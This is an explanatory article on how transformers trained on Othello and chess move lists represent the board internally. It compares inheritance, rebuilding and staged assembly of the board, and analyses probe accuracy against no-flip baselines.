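# How transformers trained on Othello and chess moves work out the current board

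## What do the models see, and what could it mean to carry a board forward?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, trained only on lists of moves from Othello games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues built the first one for *Emergent world representations* (2022). They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, the moves it proposed were almost always legal, and the researchers could tell from its internal activations whether each square was empty, black or white. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen found that transformers trained on chess games also represent the board internally.

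A person who follows a game from its score sheet keeps one board and updates it after each move. If the board at move 30 can be recovered from a transformer, the model might have computed it in a similar way, by taking the board from move 29 and updating it for move 30. It might equally have worked through all thirty moves afresh, or combined partial results from many earlier moves.

### The game

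Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Letters A to H name the columns, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from the top. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and black moves first. A move places one disc on an empty square. It is legal only if, in at least one direction along a row, column or diagonal, an unbroken run of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The discs in every such run then flip to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move.

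Othello discs never leave the board or change squares, so a filled square stays filled and a game lasts at most 60 moves. But the colour on a square can change many times, and a move at one edge can flip discs all the way across the board. For this reason, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, considers the Othello board much harder to compute than the chess board.

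### What goes in and what comes out

For a game that opens D3, C3, C4, the model receives those three names in that order, with no colours and no record of flips. Li and colleagues describe a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square outside the centre. Nanda counts 61 in his write-up, including a special token for a pass. If the list doesn't record a pass, the same player has two entries in a row, and the pass can be inferred only from the moves.

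After each move in a game, the model scores every move in its vocabulary, and training adjusts it to score the actual next move higher. For the main version, Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves, so nothing in the training rewarded good play. If each of K legal moves is equally likely, the best forecast gives each of them probability 1/K. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe the trained model's output as evenly spread in this way. On games outside the training set, the model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 championship games, and the top choice of a version trained on those was illegal 5.17% of the time.

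Memorised games cannot account for this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games from which they had removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves in their setup. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it had never met. (Some of the boards may have been familiar, since different move orders can lead to the same board.)

### One opening in full

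An Othello game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4. Black plays D3, which traps the white disc on D4 between D3 and D5 and turns it black. White plays C3, which traps D4 on the diagonal between C3 and E5 and turns it white again. Black then plays C4, which traps D4 in the row between C4 and E4 and turns it back to black. The disc on D4 has changed color on all three moves, but the move list, D3, C3, C4, doesn't include D4.

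In the table below, "mine" discs belong to the player about to move and "yours" discs belong to the opponent. Squares not shown are empty throughout.

| Square | Start, black to move | After D3, white to move | After C3, black to move | After C4, white to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | empty | empty | white, yours | white, mine |
| C4 | empty | empty | empty | black, yours |
| D3 | empty | black, yours | black, mine | black, yours |
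| D4 | white, yours | black, yours | white, yours | black, yours |
| D5 | black, mine | black, yours | black, mine | black, yours |
| E4 | black, mine | black, yours | black, mine | black, yours |
| E5 | white, yours | white, mine | white, yours | white, mine |

The colour of D4 matters a good deal for the next prediction. After the third move white has exactly two legal replies, C5 and E3. If D4 were still white, then B4, D2, D6 and F4 would be legal as well, so a model with that one disc wrong would have four illegal moves to offer. (Li and colleagues list C5, D6, E3 and F4 as the possible first moves, which fits a start with the two colours exchanged. The example then works on a mirrored board.)

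### Mine, yours and a trap in the literature

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the labels "mine" and "yours" fit Li and colleagues' model far better than "black" and "white" do. The network has to predict moves for both sides, and the rules for a legal move are the same for both when the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is.

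In absolute colours, most of the board keeps the same labels from one move to the next. In mine/yours terms, every disc that did *not* flip changes its label, because the player about to move has changed. D5 and E4 go mine, yours, mine, yours without flipping, while D4, which flips at every move, is "yours" in all four columns. A flipped disc stays "yours" because it belonged to the mover's opponent before the move and now belongs to the mover, who is the opponent of the player about to move.

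With mine as +1, yours as −1 and empty as 0, and with "played" and "flipped" equal to 1 where the latest move did that to a square and 0 elsewhere, the whole update is one line, as long as nobody passes:

new label = −(old label) − played − 2 × flipped

For D4 at the third move this gives 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, which means yours. It also gives −1 for D5 and for C4, which was just filled. Anything that carries a board forward in these terms must reverse nearly all of it at each move, except for the flipped discs, which keep their labels.

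Papers differ on whose discs count as "mine". *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) uses "mine" for the discs of the player who has *just* moved. Those discs are "yours" here, and the sections below translate the paper's results. Singh and colleagues write "theirs" for "yours" but otherwise agree with the table, as in a rule they cite that marks discs as "theirs" after a move flanks them. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) also agrees with the table. In its flipping rules, a run of "mine" discs turns over up to a disc that is "yours". Square names vary too. In Li and colleagues' paper C4 lies below B4, so the letters name rows. He and colleagues number columns from 0.

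### Steps, layers and the tools for looking inside

A transformer keeps a separate column of activations for each move in the list. Each such place in the list is a step. Counting from 1, step 3 of the example starts from the word C4 and ends with a forecast of move 4, so the board that belongs to step 3 is the board after move 3. (Nanda and colleagues have black to play at odd steps, which fits a count that starts from zero.)

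Every step begins with a vector that stands for its word, 512 numbers long in Li and colleagues' model. This running vector is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, eight in that model, numbered 0 to 7, and each layer adds to it twice. Attention heads add material from this step and earlier ones, and then an MLP adds the result of a computation on what the step now contains:

after attention = residual stream + sum of the heads' outputs

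after the layer = after attention + MLP(after attention)

An attention head can only use steps up to and including the current one. It gives each of these steps a weight, and the weights sum to 1. It applies a fixed linear map, called the head's OV circuit, to the vector at each step, multiplies each result by that step's weight, and adds the results to the vector at the current step. The OV circuit therefore determines what the head writes when it attends to a given step.

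An MLP reads only the residual stream at its own step. It consists of units called neurons, 2,048 per layer in Li and colleagues' model, each of which responds to some combination of what the stream holds. Nanda's write-up describes a neuron in layer 5 that is most active when three squares along a diagonal are, in order, empty, yours and mine, which makes a move on the empty square legal.

| | Step 1 (D3) | Step 2 (C3) | Step 3 (C4) |
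|---|---|---|---|
| Output | forecast of move 2 | forecast of move 3 | forecast of move 4 |
| Layers 2 to 7 | same pattern as layer 1 | same pattern as layer 1 | same pattern as layer 1 |
| Layer 1 heads read | step 1 after layer 0 | steps 1–2 after layer 0 | steps 1–3 after layer 0 |
| Layer 0 heads read | the word D3 | the words D3, C3 | the words D3, C3, C4 |

The rows run from bottom to top. Layer 0 processes all the steps together, then layer 1 does the same, so a head in layer 1 that attends to step 2 reads only layer 0's output at that step.

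To look inside a model, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers. A probe takes the residual stream vector at one step and layer and predicts a fact the researcher already knows, such as the state of D4. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the vector by a matrix with three columns, one each for mine, yours and empty, and turns the three scores into probabilities. In the later layers of Li and colleagues' model, linear probes classify over 99% of squares correctly. Researchers keep probes simple because, as Nanda warns, a powerful enough probe could extract the moves from the activations and compute the board itself. Its success would then reveal little about the model.

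A probe shows that information is present, and an intervention tests whether the model uses it. Nanda and colleagues take the direction that a linear probe associates with "D4 is mine", multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream while the model runs. In the example, white is to move at step 3 and D4 is black. If the intervention changes D4 from "yours" to "mine", a model that relies on this board should start predicting B4, D2, D6 and F4, even though the moves it was given have not changed.

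### Which models

Most of the findings come from the model Li and colleagues trained on random games, whose weights Nanda and colleagues reused. The other models differ enough in depth, size and training that a result from one may not hold in another.

| Model | Game and board | Layers | Width of residual stream | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Othello, 8×8 | 8 | 512 | 25 million | 20 million random-move games; a separate copy on championship games |
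| He and colleagues | Othello, 8×8 | 6 | 128 | 1.2 million | about 1 billion synthetic sequences |
| Small-board model | Othello, 6×6 | 8 | 256 | 6 million | random-move games |
| Karvonen, smaller | chess, 8×8 | 8 | 512 | 25 million | 16 million human games from the website Lichess |
| Karvonen, larger | chess, 8×8 | 16 | 512 | 50 million | the same games |

The table leaves out a few differences between the models. Li and colleagues trained theirs with dropout, which switches off random activations during training, and Nanda suspects that this led the network to learn spare copies of the same computation. He and his colleagues trained without dropout to make circuits easier to trace, but still found several features doing much the same job. Karvonen's chess models receive one character at a time, so a single move takes up several steps.

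Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello models, one with eight layers and one with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all seven induce the board layout. This makes it unlikely that an internal board is a quirk of one network, but it doesn't show that all the models compute the board in the same way.

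### Three ways to arrive at the third board

Under the inheritance hypothesis, the model updates the previous board after each move, as someone reading a score sheet would. Step 3 starts from the finished board of step 2, where D3, D5 and E4 are mine and C3, D4 and E5 are yours. It reverses all six labels and marks C4 as yours. Then it looks along the lines from C4, finds D4 trapped against E4, and cancels the reversal there. It doesn't need to revisit the moves before C4, so the update takes no more work at move 53 than at move 3. If inheritance is right, an error in the finished board at step 2 should reappear at step 3, reversed along with everything else. Nanda writes that a programmer would naturally code the game this way, but that a transformer cannot recurse like this.

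Under rebuilding, step 3 uses only the moves D3, C3 and C4 and their order, and nothing that steps 1 and 2 computed about the board. Within step 3, the model has to work out that D3 turned D4 black, that C3 could therefore turn it white, and that C4 could therefore turn it black again. Each conclusion depends on the one before, and the history grows with every move. If a researcher scrambled the boards at steps 1 and 2 but left the moves readable, step 3 should not change.

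In staged assembly, every step works on its own board at the same time, and each layer improves the estimates. After an early layer, step 3 might hold the filled squares and a provisional estimate that D4 has flipped, because C4 is new and E4 started out black. In the next layer, step 3 reads the rough boards that steps 1 and 2 have built by then, along with any flips they have registered, and corrects its own estimate before passing it to the layer above. He and colleagues traced something of this kind in their six-layer model, where a feature at move 8 drew on partial boards from moves 6 and 7 and on a flip already registered at move 8. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, argues that the information a step takes from the past must be "only partway computed", because a finished past board arrives too late to help.

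All three routes lead to the same seven discs, so reading the correct board with a probe at step 3 doesn't show which route the model used. To find that out, we need to know what information passed from steps 1 and 2 to step 3, and at which layer.

The answer may also differ from one fact about the board to another. Whether a square outside the centre is filled depends only on whether it has appeared in the move list, which Li and colleagues note is a linear function of the input. A disc's colour depends on the order of the moves and on every earlier flip along the lines through its square. A model could therefore recompute which squares are filled from the list at every step, yet work out their colours in stages.

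## Which routes from past to present does a transformer allow?

The heads in layer n read only the output of layer n − 1. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes this limit for transformers in general. At step 30, the heads in layer 3 therefore cannot use anything computed in layer 3 or above at steps 1 to 29.

Suppose the board after move 29 is complete at the end of layer 5, where *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of rule violations in Othello-GPT, reads the residual stream because accuracy is high there. At step 30, only heads in layer 6 or later can read this completed board. By then, step 30 has been through layers 0 to 5 itself, and since every step uses the same weights, its own board is normally complete too. The model therefore can't use the completed old board to build the new one in layers 0 to 5. Layers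 6 and 7 could still use it to correct a square or help predict the next move.

During a game this restriction looks wasteful, because the model has already finished computing the board for step 29 when move 30 arrives. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, attributes the restriction to training. The training program has the whole game, so it can run all the steps in parallel, one layer at a time. If layer 0 at step 30 needed a result from layer 5 at step 29, step 30 would have to wait for step 29 to reach that layer, and training would lose most of the speed that makes transformers practical. As a result, the current step can use crude results from the low layers of earlier steps while it still has many layers left to work on them, but it gets the much better results from high layers only when few layers remain.

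### Eight layers and sixty moves

Strict inheritance needs one layer per move. The starting board is always the same, so layer 0 could produce the board after move 1. The board after move 2 depends on that one, so it cannot appear before layer 1. Continuing this way, the board after move 8 appears in layer 7 at the earliest. Move 9 would need a ninth layer, and an Othello game can last 60 moves. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes this as a general problem for tracking anything that changes, because each new state has to be in a deeper layer than the one before it, until the model runs out of layers.

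Nanda and colleagues found that the Othello model's activations record which discs each move flipped. They reject the idea that the network adds up these changes from one board to the next, because that would take as many layers as the longest game has moves. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues make the same argument in a footnote to their post on heuristics, noting that a language model has only as many serial steps as it has layers.

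Strict inheritance would also limit what probes can find. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) predict that if a model applies one update per layer, a probe at layer l should find the correct state for only the first l steps of the sequence. With eight layers and 60 moves, even a probe at the last layer would find the correct board for only 13% of a full-length game. Linear probes on Othello-GPT are far better at recovering the board.

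### The last-touch rule

A board can also be worked out without the previous one. A disc takes a colour only when a player places or flips it, and the colour is always that player's. So **a disc has the colour of whoever last placed or flipped it**, and everything that happened on its square before then is irrelevant.

In mine/yours terms the rule becomes a matter of odd and even. Let t be the current step and s the last step that touched the square. As long as nobody passes:

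- if t − s is even, the player who has just moved made the last touch, and the disc is yours;
- if t − s is odd, the player about to move made it, and the disc is mine.

At step 3 of the opening D3, C3, C4, the disc on D3 was last touched two steps back, at step 1, so it is "yours". The disc on C3 was last touched one step back, so it is "mine". The disc on D4 was flipped at step 3 itself, a distance of zero, so it is "yours". An untouched starting disc keeps its original colour, which the model can learn as a constant.

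If every step carried correct played and flipped features, one search over the past would give the colour of any square. The search can go straight to the relevant step, however many moves back it is, without needing any intermediate board. A square's colour behaves like a memory cell that each input either overwrites or leaves alone, and *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single transformer layer can simulate such a cell.

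An attention head has one set of weights for all 64 squares, but different squares have their last touch at different steps. In principle, a head can handle this by giving each step twice the weight of the step before. The latest touch on any square then outweighs all the earlier ones together (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1). If a touch by black counts as +1 and a touch by white as −1, the sign of each square's weighted sum gives its colour, and the same weights work for every square. This becomes impractical over a long game. At move 60 the weight on move 1 would be less than 10⁻¹⁸, and the contribution of a disc untouched since the opening would be lost to rounding error. A real network has to spread the job over several heads and layers, which a later section covers.

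Another route is to count flips. A disc has its original colour if it has flipped an even number of times since its placement, and the opposite colour if the number is odd. D4 starts white, flips three times and ends up black. Liu and colleagues show that one layer can also do this kind of odd-or-even count, with attention adding up the events and the MLP working out whether the total is odd. The order of the flips doesn't matter, but a single missed flip anywhere in the game makes the answer wrong. Under the last-touch rule, an error about one touch doesn't affect the answer if a later touch overrides it.

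### Flips depend on the board, and the board depends on flips

Both routes assume that the flips are known, but finding them is the hard part. To tell which discs a move flipped, you need the colours along the lines through the new disc just before the move. Those colours depend on earlier flips, which depend on still earlier boards.

In the opening D3, C3, C4, each move flips D4, and the second and third flips are possible only because of the flip before. Working out the flips strictly in order therefore takes three rounds for three moves, so the last-touch rule saves no rounds.

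In this particular opening, a network could find all three flips in parallel from the filled squares alone, because every move in the list is legal and every legal move flips something. A flip needs at least two filled squares in a line next to the new disc, one to turn over and one to enclose it. When black plays C4, the square above it, C3, is filled, but the square behind C3 is empty. D3 and D5, on the diagonals, also have empty squares behind them. Only the row to the right has two filled squares, D4 and E4, so D4 must have flipped, whatever the colours were. The same reasoning works for the earlier moves, D3 and C3.

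By move 4, the filled squares alone no longer determine which discs flip. If white plays C5, there are two filled squares above it (C4 and C3) and two to its right (D5 and E5). Because the move is legal, at least one of these lines must contain a flip, but working out which requires knowing the discs' colours. C3 and E5 are white, so both C4 and D5 flip. White's other legal reply, E3, is ambiguous in the same way. As the board fills up, moves have more and longer lines of discs around them, so the filled squares alone determine less and less.

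Fan and colleagues tested transformers on a task with a similar loop. An agent moves on a small grid by going forward, turning left or turning right, and the model has to predict the agent's position after 100 random actions. The effect of "forward" depends on which way the agent is facing and whether it is at the edge, and both depend on earlier actions. A standard transformer reached 68% accuracy. Their modified version, in which every layer can use the results that high layers computed at earlier steps, reached 100%.

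In another of their tasks, the model had to follow simple programs whose statements change variables, sometimes only if a variable has a certain value. With three variables, the standard transformer scored 33.7% and the modified one 99.1%. Doubling the standard model from four layers to eight raised its score only to 47.4%. These results show that training can easily fail on such loops, but they don't rule out a solution in a few layers. The walking task also had only 10,000 training sequences, compared with Othello-GPT's 20 million games.

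### What "only partway computed" rules out

The commenter on Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues' post concludes from the layer limit that information about the past must be "only partway computed", and applies the same reasoning to which discs each move flips. A single component that alone decided this for every move would need its own earlier outputs as inputs, and a transformer cannot feed them back. The commenter's best guess is that the partway results in Othello-GPT are heuristic, probably true but not certain.

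The argument holds for finished boards. If the network computes each final board from the one before it, the chain breaks off after a handful of moves, however the network uses its layers. Having each layer apply several moves at a time doesn't help if the layers simply memorise the outcomes. To get through 60 moves in eight layers, some layers would have to apply eight moves each, and such a layer would face up to 60⁸ move lists, or about 170 trillion. Most of these are illegal, but the rest are still far too many for an MLP with 2,048 neurons to memorise. Liu and colleagues make the same objection to chunking in general, since a layer's width has to grow exponentially with the length of the chunk unless the layer exploits some structure in the task.

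The limit is on the number of successive stages. Each stage can still reach any earlier move, since a head can attend to move 1 as easily as to move 59. The limit also allows an individual link from one board to the next, as long as the earlier board is still a rough one, so staged assembly remains possible. A network can also have several flip detectors in different layers, each working from the estimates of the layer below, though no single detector can do everything.

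It also doesn't follow that a partly computed result is only "probably true", because a partial result can be either an estimate of the whole board that is right on most squares or an exact answer to a smaller question, such as whether D4 is filled. The commenter mentions one way to get an exact partial answer, in which the network completes the upper half of the board before the lower half, but dismisses it as a waste of capacity whenever all the play is in one half.

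### The KV cache and what it stores

At every layer, each attention head computes a key and a value from the residual stream at each step. The key determines how much weight a later step gives to this one, and the value contains the information passed on. The first half of the OV circuit produces the value, and the second half writes the weighted sum of values into the current step. Earlier steps contribute to later ones only through these keys and values. The layer 3 keys and values at step 29 are computed from the stream after layer 2, so if that stream holds a half-finished board, they can carry parts of it to later steps.

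A program that runs the model on a growing list of moves usually keeps these vectors in memory, in the KV cache. Li, Hopkins and colleagues' model has a width of 512 and eight layers, so the cache grows by 512 × 2 × 8 = 8,192 numbers with each move. When move 30 arrives, the program computes only the new column and reads the earlier vectors from the cache. It could also discard the cache and recompute all 30 columns. As nostalgebraist explains, both procedures carry out the same computation and give the same output, because no column depends on later moves, so the columns for moves 1 to 29 come out the same each time.

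Whether a program uses a cache therefore doesn't show whether the model inherits the board from earlier steps or rebuilds it from the moves. Even if the program recomputes everything at every move, the model may still read partial boards from the recomputed earlier columns. If the program has a cache, later steps may use the stored keys and values only to get the names of the moves. The rebuilding hypothesis concerns what the heads take from earlier columns, whether those columns were cached or recomputed.

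Some evidence suggests that earlier steps prepare material for later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares a normal six-layer Othello model with a "myopic" one, whose training does not reward an earlier step for results that only help later steps. Probes detected a much weaker representation of the board in the myopic model, as one would expect if the board depends on work done at earlier steps. But the myopic model's training was much less stable, and it never predicted moves as well as the normal one, so its weaker board representation may just be another result of poor training.

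### Shortcuts that combine moves before applying them

For some tasks, a transformer can compute the exact result of many updates with relatively few layers. Liu and colleagues prove this for any system with a finite number of states, where a fixed rule gives the next state from the current state and the next input. A transformer can track such a system through T inputs with a number of layers that grows only as log T. It combines the changes that the inputs cause before computing which state those changes apply to.

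A transformer can track three cups being swapped by combining the instructions in groups. Two successive swaps amount to one rearrangement, which can be worked out without knowing what is under the cups. After one layer, step 2 can hold the net effect of instructions 1 and 2, and step 4 the net effect of 3 and 4. After the next layer, step 4 can hold the net effect of all four. The number of instructions that each step covers doubles with every layer. Each intermediate result is "partway computed" because it covers only part of the list, but it is exact rather than a guess.

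Trained networks do learn solutions like this. Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. To see how information travelled, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for all steps up to a chosen point. If a network combines stretches by doubling, the number of steps that must be restored to recover the original answer should grow exponentially from layer to layer, and it did. Some models also computed early on whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, and used that to narrow down the answer. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any model, though they caution that a network using a given algorithm must show such signatures, but showing them doesn't prove that it uses that algorithm.

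On depth alone, Othello-GPT could do the same with room to spare:

| After layer | Moves covered at one per layer | Moves covered by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 32 |
| 5 | 6 | 60 (whole game) |
| 7 | 8 | 60 (whole game) |

Doubling only works if a stretch of moves has a compact summary, so the sixth row may not explain why the board is so readable after layer 5. Cup swaps do have such a summary, since any number of them amounts to a single rearrangement, no bigger than the ones it came from. Liu and colleagues' general proof doesn't require a compact summary, but it needs a network about as wide as the number of possible states. *MetaOthello* (2026), which defines Othello formally as a rule that turns a move and a board into a new board, allows each of 64 squares three states. That makes 3⁶⁴ boards, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰. Only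 some of them can occur in a game, but a residual stream of 512 numbers is still clearly too narrow for this construction.

There is reason to doubt that Othello moves have some structure that lets them combine more efficiently. The effect of playing C4 depends on the discs already on the board. Five squares lie to its right, so anything from zero to four discs may flip in that direction. Over all eight directions there are 5,760 possible combinations, of which only the one without any flips is illegal. Eight separate rules, one for each direction from C4, are still enough to describe this move. But if white then plays C5, the fate of D4 depends on both the discs in row 4 and those on the diagonal from C5 through D4 to G1, so the rule for the pair of moves has to include both lines. A third move can bring in further lines, and the summary keeps growing, while the summary for the cups stays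 the same size. This does not prove that no compact summary exists. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether the mechanisms they found carry over to other tasks.

Othello-GPT may not need an exact summary. A game has at most 60 moves, and many flips can be determined from which squares are filled or from a few nearby discs. The last-touch rule, whose results take little computation to combine, can turn those flips into colours. Each further layer can then use the improved colours to correct errors in the previous layer's flips.

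## How accurately can the board be read out, and what should that be compared with?

If each layer corrects a rough board, the board should be nearly right somewhere in the stack. To look for it, Li and colleagues trained probes for each of the 64 squares, in a linear and a non-linear version. In the formulas below, x is the residual stream at one step, 512 numbers long, and p(x) holds three probabilities, for black, white and empty:

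linear probe: p(x) = softmax(W x)

non-linear probe: p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

As before, the matrix W produces one score per label. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In the non-linear probe, W₂ first computes intermediate sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ computes the scores from the results.

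The linear probes did poorly. Their error rate never fell below 20% on the model trained on random games, compared with a low of 26.7% on an untrained network with random weights. The non-linear probes got down to 1.7% on the model trained on random games and 9.4% on the one trained on championship games, but stayed above 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues took this to mean that if the model represents the board, it doesn't do so in a simple linear way.

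Linear probes were much more accurate when they labelled pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When Nanda and colleagues tested their linear probes on 1,000 held-out games, the best reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black, white and empty stayed at about 75%.

### Why black and white need a multiplication

Let a disc's colour be +1 for black and −1 for white, and its owner +1 for mine and −1 for yours. Let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then:

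colour = owner × s

A linear probe can add the owner and s, but it can't multiply them. A non-linear probe can do it with two intermediate sums:

owner × s = ReLU(owner + s) + ReLU(−owner − s) − 1

When the owner and s have the same sign, one of the ReLU terms is 2 and the result is +1. When the signs differ, both terms are 0 and the result is −1. So if a model stores who owns each disc and whose turn it is, a non-linear probe can compute the disc's colour from the two, but a linear probe can't.

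In that case a linear black/white probe can still detect which squares are filled, but it can barely distinguish their colours. Averaged over a 60-move game, about 47% of the squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score 47 + 53/2, or 73.5%, which is close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues report.

The same arithmetic probably explains the random network's accuracy. Even with random weights, attention heads mix information about earlier moves into the current step, and a linear probe can recover from it which squares have been played. An untrained network is therefore a harder baseline to beat than it sounds. Nanda and colleagues also report a random-network baseline, but it scores 37% at best, less than a probe would get by answering "empty" every time. Li and colleagues' random network, which scores about 73%, is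 the better baseline.

### The column labelled x⁰

Nanda and colleagues report a score for each layer, and the first score in the mine/yours row is 90.9%, in the column labelled x⁰. They define x⁰ as the residual stream before layer 0. But at that point the vector for step 30, for example, contains only move 30 and the step number, which is far too little information to recover 90% of the board.

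Another of their results points the same way. When they applied their probe at the start of the stream, it told empty squares from filled ones only 76.8% of the time. A three-way answer can't be right more often than the empty-or-filled part of it, so 90.9% is out of reach there. The score almost certainly belongs after layer 0, which puts the best score, 99.6%, after layer 6. (The notation isn't consistent either. It takes the final prediction from x⁷, and in an eight-layer model that is the output of the last layer only if x⁰ is the output of the first.)

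In the rows for black and white, the x⁰ column seems to mean "before layer 0". The scores there, 62.2% for the linear probe and 63.4% for the non-linear one, are close to the 61.8% from guessing each square's most common label at each step. In the next column the non-linear score rises to 88.6%, almost exactly what Li and colleagues found after layer 0. Reading down a column therefore compares different depths. After layer 0, the scores are 90.9% for the linear mine/yours probe, 88.6% for the non-linear black/white probe and 74.8% for the linear black/white probe.

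### From squares to whole boards

An accuracy of 99.5% per square means an average of 0.32 wrong squares per board. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, the whole board would be right about 73% of the time (0.995⁶⁴).

| Accuracy per square | Wrong squares per board, on average | Boards with all 64 squares right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 90.9% | 5.8 | 0.2% |
| 98.6% | 0.9 | 41% |
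| 99.0% | 0.64 | 53% |
| 99.5% | 0.32 | 73% |
| 99.6% | 0.26 | 77% |

Without the assumption of independence, the share of perfect boards could be anywhere from 68%, if no board had more than one wrong square, to 99.5%, if the errors all fell on the same few boards.

In Othello, errors are likely to cluster on the same boards. A single move can flip a whole line of discs, so misjudging that line may put several squares wrong at once. A wrong colour can also cause errors in working out which discs a later move flips. Nanda and colleagues find that accuracy drops towards the end of the game, which concentrates errors on late boards. The proportion of perfect boards is therefore probably above 73%, but we can't tell from these averages by how much.

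Checking whether errors bunch over time would be more informative, since errors would carry over from one step to the next if each board were strictly inherited from the previous one. An average over all steps can't show whether the same squares stay wrong or the errors come and go.

### What a board without flips would score

Much of the board is easy to predict, since most squares are empty early in a game and some discs keep the colour they started with. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how accurately the board can be predicted from such information by training classifiers on short summaries of the move list. The summaries are computed without simulating any flips, and the classifiers have no access to the model's activations.

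The first summary contains only the move number and the location of the square. The second adds whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and how far it is from the latest move. The third adds whether anyone has ever played the square, which player did, and how many moves ago. This gives the board as it would look if discs never flipped. After the opening D3, C3, C4, that board is wrong only at D4, which it shows as white instead of black. Later in a game, many more discs have changed color.

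Garg used the model that Li and colleagues had released and tested the summaries and the probes on the same squares, taken from eight random steps in each of 1,000 random games.

| Method | Black / white / empty | Mine / yours / empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 46% | 46% |
| Move number and location of the square | 62% | 62% |
| Also the last four moves | 66% | 66% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 80% | 81% |
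| Linear probe on the activations | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Non-linear probe on the activations | 89.2% | 98.5% |

A linear black/white probe does worse than a board on which nothing ever flips. Its 74.5% is thus no evidence that the model tracks flips at all. For mine and yours, the no-flip summary reaches 81%, which leaves 19 percentage points for flips to explain. The linear probe picks up nearly 18 of them:

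share recovered = (98.6 − 81) / (100 − 81) ≈ 92%

The gap between the linear probe and the no-flip summary is wider on filled squares, where the owner has to be worked out. The no-flip summary gets the owner right on only 65% of them, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The linear probe gets about 97% of them right even if all its errors fall on filled squares.

Garg tests whether the model or the probe works out the flips by giving the same type of linear classifier two different inputs. On mine/yours labels, the classifier scores 80.8% with the no-flip summary alone and 98.9% with the summary plus the activations. A linear classifier can't simulate Othello from the summary, so most of the extra 18 points must come from the model's computation. With black/white labels, adding the activations makes no difference.

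Garg's non-linear black/white probe is 89.2% accurate, which closes only 45% of the gap between the no-flip board's 80% accuracy and 100%. This low figure probably reflects a shortage of training data for the probe, not something missing from the model. Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the earlier work, and for that reason describes his probe scores as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best non-linear probe was 98.3% accurate, which would close about 91% of the gap from the same baseline.

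The 19 points also don't measure exact flip tracking. The third summary already allows for flips on average, because a classifier can use a disc's age to estimate how likely it is to have been flipped. Garg notes that a baseline with rough rules for guessing flips would score even higher, leaving less to explain. Such rules aren't hard to find. In the first few moves of a game, for example, the filled squares alone can determine which disc was flipped.

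The 90.9% accuracy after layer 0 is about 10 points above the no-flip baseline, or roughly half of what flips add. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different games and very different amounts of training data. The heads in layer 0 have only the moves as input, so the model gains about half of the flip-dependent accuracy before inheritance could begin. It gains the other half in later layers, where the accuracy figures don't distinguish between the hypotheses.

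### Other ways of reading the same board

An ordinary set of linear probes treats "C4 is mine" and "D4 is mine" as unrelated directions. There are 64 × 3 = 192 such directions, each 512 numbers long. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, use a probe that describes squares and labels separately. It learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label, together with a linear map that turns the residual stream into a matrix B. The score for a label on a square is then:

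score = rᵀ B f

With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe reaches 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size by a standard method lowers their accuracy to 85%, so staying accurate with fewer parameters depends on separating squares from labels. The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the squares whose vectors are nearest to a given square's vector are its neighbours on the Othello board.

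The label vectors have two main axes, one separating empty from filled squares and the other separating mine from yours. If a model stored the board in this form, it could switch the whole board to the next player's viewpoint with one simple operation, reversing the second axis, whereas separate probes would suggest 64 separate changes. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model stores the board this way, and they leave the mechanisms to future work.

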